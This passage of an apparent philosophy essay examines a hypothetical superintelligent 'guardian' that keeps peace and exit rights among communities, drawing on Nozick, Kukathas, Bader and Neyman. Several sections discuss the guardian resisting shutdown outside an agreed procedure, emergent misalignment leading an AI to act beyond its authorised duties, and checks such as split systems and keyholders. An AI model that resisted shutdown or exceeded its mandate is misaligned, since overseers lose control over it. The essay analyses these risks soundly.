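The guardian could instead ask whether the mind would endorse its own making once it knew everything about it. This test leaves the verdict to the mind itself, but it is the easiest for a designer to defeat, because whoever builds in the faith can build in approval of having it. Sun Probe knows how and why its makers built it, and is delighted. Schwitzgebel adds that even sincere approval wouldn't show that the makers acted rightly. He imagines parents who have a child only on the understanding that they will give him a happy life and painlessly kill him at nine, so that they can spend the money on something else. The child might prefer this to never having lived, and the parents would still act wrongly. A refusal to endorse carries much more weight, since a mind that objects to its own making despite its designers' efforts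 has almost certainly thought for itself.

| | Could it have come to disagree? | Did someone make it in order to agree? | Would it endorse its making? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder who edits her own brain | Before the edit, yes; afterwards, no | She did it to herself | Yes, and the edit may ensure it |
| Copy of a loyal founder | Yes, given time and no restarts | Probably, if the community copied only the loyal | Probably |
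| Mind designed with unshakeable faith | No | Yes, if the founders ordered it | Yes, by design |
| Mind designed to be devout but able to doubt | Yes, though perhaps rarely | Yes, if the founders ordered it | Usually, and a refusal is informative |

The first test seems the most useful because it measures whether a member might one day want to leave, which is what an exit right requires. The second helps mainly with votes, where the harm comes from creating minds to add to the count. The third test should count only when its answer is no.

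These tests all work better before a community makes new minds than after. The guardian could require designers to show that a new kind of mind can lose its faith, and to let each one spend part of its first years among people who don't share that faith. A mind that begins inside the merging valley's shared mind would need time on its own before anyone took its wish to stay as consent. If the founders mainly want workers, they could use machines that clearly lack consciousness and would have no vote, though Schwitzgebel and Garza warn against building anything whose status is in doubt.

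Voting rules are harder. The guardian could give all the copies of one founder a single shared vote on the covenant until they had lived separately for, say, twenty years. The million copies of 100 founders would then cast 100 votes in total. That would stop anyone from gaining votes by making copies, but it would also treat a million people as less than equal because of how others made them.

If the guardian arrives after the million minds have been created, it has fewer options. Bales's argument is against creating such minds and doesn't cover how to treat them once they exist. Deleting them would be killing them, and rewriting them so that they could doubt would be a second alteration they hadn't asked for. The guardian could offer each mind a few years in another community and a standing option to become able to doubt. Minds with unshakeable faith would probably refuse both. The guardian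 would then have to leave them on the island and stop the founders from making more.

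## Who can change or leave the guardian's rules

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* raises the concern that stopping communities from creating digital minds that never want to leave would extend the guardian's role well beyond keeping the peace. Someone would have to decide which designs were acceptable. The guardian would already be reserving land, opening space, judging what counts as manipulation and talking to children in private. An islander who disliked how it did any of this could move to the mainland, but the same guardian would be in charge there.

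### An authority with no exit

Exit rights do not enforce themselves, as *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out. Self-interest might keep the peace without an enforcer in a world so rich that nobody gained from fighting, but exit rights need courts, treaties or some other authority that can overrule even the most powerful party. No community can be free to leave that authority, because it could then stop its own members from leaving.

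The survey says this problem is probably not fatal, because classical liberalism has the same problem and relies on the state to handle it. A state that protects a nun's right to leave her convent can't let the convent opt out of state policing. People can emigrate, but nearly always to another state's territory, so almost nobody can leave the system of states altogether.

The comparison is weaker when some parties are far more capable than others. A police officer and an abbot are roughly equals, but a guardian has to be stronger than its strongest subject. The plateau farmers need little more than a county police force, but restraining the merging valley may take a superintelligence, and the farmers would then have to live under it too. A right to leave would be worth nothing if whoever controls the strongest AI could easily stop people from leaving. The survey therefore lists meaningful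 exit under such extreme differences as an unproven assumption.

### Whether installing the guardian is the largest irreversible choice

The guardian would bind eight billion people and everyone born after them, compared with 62,000 people and their descendants under the covenant. The covenant's founders all agreed to it, but a guardian created by treaty would have the consent of a few governments at most. Islanders could also leave the covenant by moving away, which no one could do under a worldwide guardian. Even if the world were treated as a single community, the conditional view would not allow it to install a guardian.

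The guardian would settle much less of each person's life than the covenant does. Neyman argues in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* that creating such a guardian need not lock in much, because it would mostly keep the peace and leave decisions about the universe to wiser people later. One commenter doubted that an AI could be "in charge of the world, but also really chill", and replied that giving a single machine control of all military force is already a form of mass disempowerment and lock-in.

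A rule against permanent rules also poses a logical problem, because it seems to need to be permanent itself. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* suggests treating it like a constitution, which people can amend only with very broad agreement. The survey expresses doubt that this fully works, because a rule that is hard enough to change is effectively locked in, and advanced AI may narrow the gap between "hard to change" and "permanent". If something has to be permanent, the survey favors a pluralist framework as "the least-committal commitment", since the mistakes typical of such a framework can still be corrected.

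A guardian can correct many of its mistakes. If it wrongly turns back one ship, it can let the next one through. A mistake in the rules about which minds count as persons is harder to correct, because the guardian will keep protecting the wrong minds until somebody can change the rules.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick accepts that a permanently voluntary framework would rule out some choices, but he still thinks the framework should be fixed as voluntary because it leaves room for so many different ways of life. He doesn't want to fix the central authority permanently, and he leaves how to control it to the existing literature on federations and checks and balances. The framework and the authority are easy to separate in a human government, because voters can replace the officials and keep the constitution. But if the enforcer is an AI whose commitment to the framework exists only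 in its training, replacing the AI also means rebuilding that commitment.

### Kukathas against the minimal state

Nozick says in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that his framework is equivalent to the minimal state. Kukathas (2012), in *E pluribus plurum, or, how to fail to get to utopia*, disagrees and thinks Nozick went wrong earlier in the book, when he rejected anarchy. In his view, a state can never be only a framework for other people's ideas of how to live, because it has its own idea and can defend it by force. It acts on that idea when, for example, it taxes people or decides how easy to make exit. A review of *The Cambridge Companion to Nozick's Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, which contains the chapter, says that Kukathas would do without a state. Communities with no government above them would form, attract members and dissolve, and this would do the sorting that Nozick wanted a state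 to protect.

In *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, Mark Friedman replies that Nozick was defending an ideal state. His reply relies on Nozick's account of how a state could begin. People without a government, who mostly respect one another's rights, hire firms to protect them. Because protection is a natural monopoly, one firm comes to dominate and, after some further steps, becomes a minimal state without violating anyone's rights. Friedman asks how anyone could take that state away without violating the rights of the people who freely created it. He accepts that there are many reasons to doubt that a state could arise this way, but thinks they would not show that a minimal state is incompatible with Nozick's utopia.

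Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, finds that Nozick's theory of rights and his argument from utopia fit together less well than Nozick claimed. The argument from utopia shows at most that a state should do no more than a minimal state does, which leaves room for a state that does less, or for no state at all. This supports Kukathas's position. The two arguments also conflict over exit. Suppose a covenant founder signs a contract to stay for life and later wants to leave. Nozick's theory of rights lets the islanders hold her to the contract, but the argument from utopia doesn't, because the island stops being her utopia once she would rather live elsewhere. A guardian instructed to follow Nozick would therefore have conflicting guidance on whether to send a boat for her.

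A superintelligent guardian would address part of Kukathas's objection. Neyman suggests that it might earn its own resources in the world economy, so poor communities would not need to pay taxes for it. It would also have no relatives to promote and would not need to win elections. Engineers might even be able to build Friedman's ideal state if they learned to train an AI to perform a short list of duties and nothing else.

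But that may be very hard. A commenter on Neyman's essay cites emergent misalignment, the finding that training an AI to behave badly in one narrow way can make it behave badly in many others. The commenter infers that a well-behaved watchman would also have many values besides keeping the peace, so nobody could trust it to be politically neutral. Kukathas makes a similar complaint about states. An AI with other values might also act outside its authorised scope to serve them, and its developers would have to show that it reliably would not. A guardian needs this reliability more than any other system, because nobody could stop it if it exceeded its duties.

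A superintelligence also makes Friedman's defence harder to use. The dominant firm in Nozick's story wins its clients one at a time, and they could have hired someone else. If a few governments install a guardian that prevents anyone from building a rival, people will not have chosen it individually or had an alternative. A guardian would also be harder to resist. People living under a bad state can hide their income or refuse to fight, and soldiers sometimes change sides, but a guardian would not depend on anyone's cooperation.

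Advanced AI strengthens Kukathas's case against trusting the guardian, but it is an even bigger problem for his alternative, which is to have no guardian. Anarchy among villages may be tolerable because no village can conquer all the others. If communities had their own superintelligences, one successful aggressor could end every experiment at once, as Yudkowsky feared in 2001.

### Whether the framework is neutral

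Suppose a clan believes that membership is like being someone's sister, in that nobody chooses it and nobody can resign. In the clan's view, a woman who moves to the city is still a member and still owes her parents a home in their old age. Some real traditions hold similar views. Traditional Jewish law, for example, still counts a Jew who converts to another religion as a Jew.

A guardian that protects exit treats the clan as a club that members are free to leave. When the woman reaches the harbour, the guardian acts on her view of what she owes rather than her parents'. It also changes life for people who never try to leave. If it privately asks all adults once a year whether they want to leave, a son who stays to care for his father has now turned down an offer. The clan might say that this has replaced a duty with a preference, even though nobody has left.

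Part of the liberal reply is that any framework imposes its ideals on people who would prefer another. Bader makes this point, noting that people under Nozick's framework can choose their community but not the framework itself. He thinks Nozick's framework is special because it can, at least in principle, satisfy everyone's wishes about which community to belong to. It can't satisfy everyone's wishes about where other people should belong, because those wishes conflict.

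Bader makes this argument about communities that want to conquer their neighbours. The framework allows such a community to exist and govern itself by its own principles, and forbids only the conquest. By the same reasoning, the clan could teach that membership is permanent, keep the woman's name in its records and call her a deserter, but it could not send men to bring her back.

The clan can reasonably reply that its members' wishes don't divide so neatly. A man who wants to belong to a clan that nobody can leave has a wish about his own community, and the guardian can fully satisfy it only while everyone else happens to want to stay. Classifying his wish as one about other people assumes that membership is each person's own affair, which the clan disputes.

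The liberal would do better to stop claiming complete neutrality and compare what each side would lose. If the guardian sides with the woman, her parents lose her company and care but keep their clan and their beliefs. If it sides with her parents, she loses control over where she lives and what she does every day. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* similarly describes liberal pluralism as a commitment against domination that would accept a world with only one way of life if people had freely chosen it. Opposition to domination is itself a substantive value, and people who put family duty above freedom can reasonably reject it.

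This reply works best for a bare rule against holding people by force. It is weaker for the private offers, payments and lessons that make exit effective, because these reach people who have not asked for help. A guardian could reduce the damage by letting each adult cancel her yearly offer, and by teaching children that the clan regards membership as permanent when it teaches them how to get to the city. But helping people leave will still make the framework less neutral towards communities like the clan, and anyone who wants effective exit has to accept some loss of neutrality.

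### Amendment by the major powers

Neyman would let a consensus of the world's major powers amend the watchman's duties. He warns against naming the United States and China in the procedure, since they may not matter much in a hundred years, and compares this to an old treaty that would still give the Vatican great power today. The UN Charter has this problem because it names five permanent members of the Security Council and requires all five to ratify any amendment. India, now the most populous country, has no permanent seat, and any of the five can stop it from getting one.

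Using a formula to define the major powers avoids naming anyone but can be just as bad. Suppose a major power is any country with at least 5% of world output. In Davidson's simplest growth model, if one country starts with 60% of output and the other with 40%, the smaller country's share falls below 5% after about sixteen years. The larger country is then the only major power, so it can form a consensus by itself. Counting by population would instead reward the merging valley for copying itself. On either measure, 50,000 islanders would have no say in the rules that protect them.

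The number of votes an amendment needs also matters. Suppose each of nine powers has a 90% chance of supporting a good change and a 30% chance of supporting a bad one.

| Votes needed | Good change passes | Bad change passes | Bad change passes at least once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of nine | 99.9% | 9.9% | Almost certain |
| Six of nine | 99.2% | 2.5% | 92% |
| All nine | 39% | 0.002% | 0.2% |

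If each vote is independent of the last, unanimity, the strictest rule, looks best over a long future, because people can propose a good change again. After five attempts, the change would have a 91% chance of having passed. But a power that benefits from a flaw in the rules will vote to keep it every time, so under unanimity the flaw could last as long as the power does.

Consensus can also gradually enlarge the guardian's role. In a satirical chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, people voluntarily sell one another shares in the right to make decisions about their lives, such as what to wear and whom to marry. Eventually each person owns one share in everybody, and a mass meeting makes everyone's decisions. When some young people refuse to join, a board member says they consented by growing up there, but hardly anyone accepts the argument. The powers could similarly give the guardian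 one reasonable new duty after another until it ran every community. They could also keep the wording of the rules and change who sits on the panel that interprets them, since the panel might be easier to capture than the amendment process.

### Expiry dates

Neyman takes encouragement from the US Constitution's compromises over the slave trade and the representation of states. The Constitution protected both from amendment, but only the slave trade protection had an expiry date. Congress could not ban the import of slaves until 1808, and a ban took effect on the first day of that year. No state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, so Wyoming, with about 600,000 people, still has as many senators as California, with about 39 million.

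An expiry date would similarly keep the guardian's first designers from ruling forever. Suppose its authority lapses after thirty years unless the world votes to renew it. But as with the division of space, what each side can demand depends on what happens if talks fail. If failure means a return to war, the community that can rearm fastest can demand almost anything in exchange for its vote. That community would probably be the merging valley, and the farmers would have nothing to bargain with.

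The guardian could instead continue unless people voted to end it. That would remove the threat, but inertia would favour the original rules, and a superintelligence that advised the voters could easily persuade them not to end it yet. A better arrangement might give each duty its own expiry date. The rules on reserved land could lapse after twenty years, the guardian's power to inspect laboratories after forty, and the ban on invasions last. People would learn how they managed without each duty while the guardian still kept the peace. But whoever set the dates would greatly influence the outcome, since a community could wait for the rule that restrained it to lapse while its neighbours were still bound by theirs.

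### Several guardians

If the United States and China could not agree on one system, Neyman suggests that a Chinese guardian might oversee the United States and its allies while an American one oversaw everyone else. He doesn't know what would happen if they disagreed, for instance over Taiwan. The plan would also lock in its first holders of power more openly than any other plan. Someone born in Nigeria in 2090, for example, would live under an American guardian because of a rivalry that might have ended decades earlier.

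Another option is to divide the guardian's work among three systems. One decides what to do, another checks that the decision is within the rules, and a third carries it out. Suppose each has a 5% chance of corruption over a century, and all three must agree before the guardian uses force. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three become corrupt is about one in 8,000. If developers built all three from the same model, it could be close to 5%. With independent failures, there is also a 14% chance that at least one becomes corrupt, and that one could block the others from stopping an invasion. Dividing the guardian therefore reduces the risk of tyranny but makes it more likely that the guardian can't act when it needs to.

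Separate territories come closest to offering exit from a guardian, since an islander could move to a territory that another guardian protects. Nozick considered trying slightly different frameworks in different parts of a country and letting each part learn from the others, but he thought they would still need some framework in common. Guardians would also need one to keep the borders between them open. If they agreed to return people who left, as countries extradite suspects, nobody could escape any of them. A council that watched the guardians would itself need oversight. Another reader of Neyman's essay, who proposed such a council of AIs and human overseers, expected that its founding powers would constantly be tempted to evade it and seize a decisive lead. He thought it might serve as a stepping stone but doubted that it would last.

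### A guardian that people can retire

Neyman would also let the major powers retire the guardian. Until then, it would resist any attempt to shut it down or change its aims outside the agreed procedure, so it has to be able to tell a genuine retirement from a coup. If nine people hold keys and any seven can switch it off, a faction that bribes three of them can keep the guardian in power indefinitely. If two keys were enough, a community planning an attack would have to corrupt only two people, and keyholders who hadn't been corrupted could threaten retirement to get whatever they wanted.

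The outcome also depends on who takes over the guardian's duties. Neyman thinks countries might freely form a world government, which the watchman would not prevent. If the guardian handed its duties to that government, people would gain a vote but still could not move anywhere outside its rule. If the guardian gave up its duties without a successor, the race to build a superintelligence could start again, and the winner might permanently stop anyone from building another guardian.

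The safest form of retirement would be a trial. The guardian could withdraw from one region for ten years and return if a community there invaded another or stopped its members from leaving. People would learn whether they still needed it. But they would not really be free of the guardian until it could no longer return, and after that nobody could undo the retirement if things went badly.
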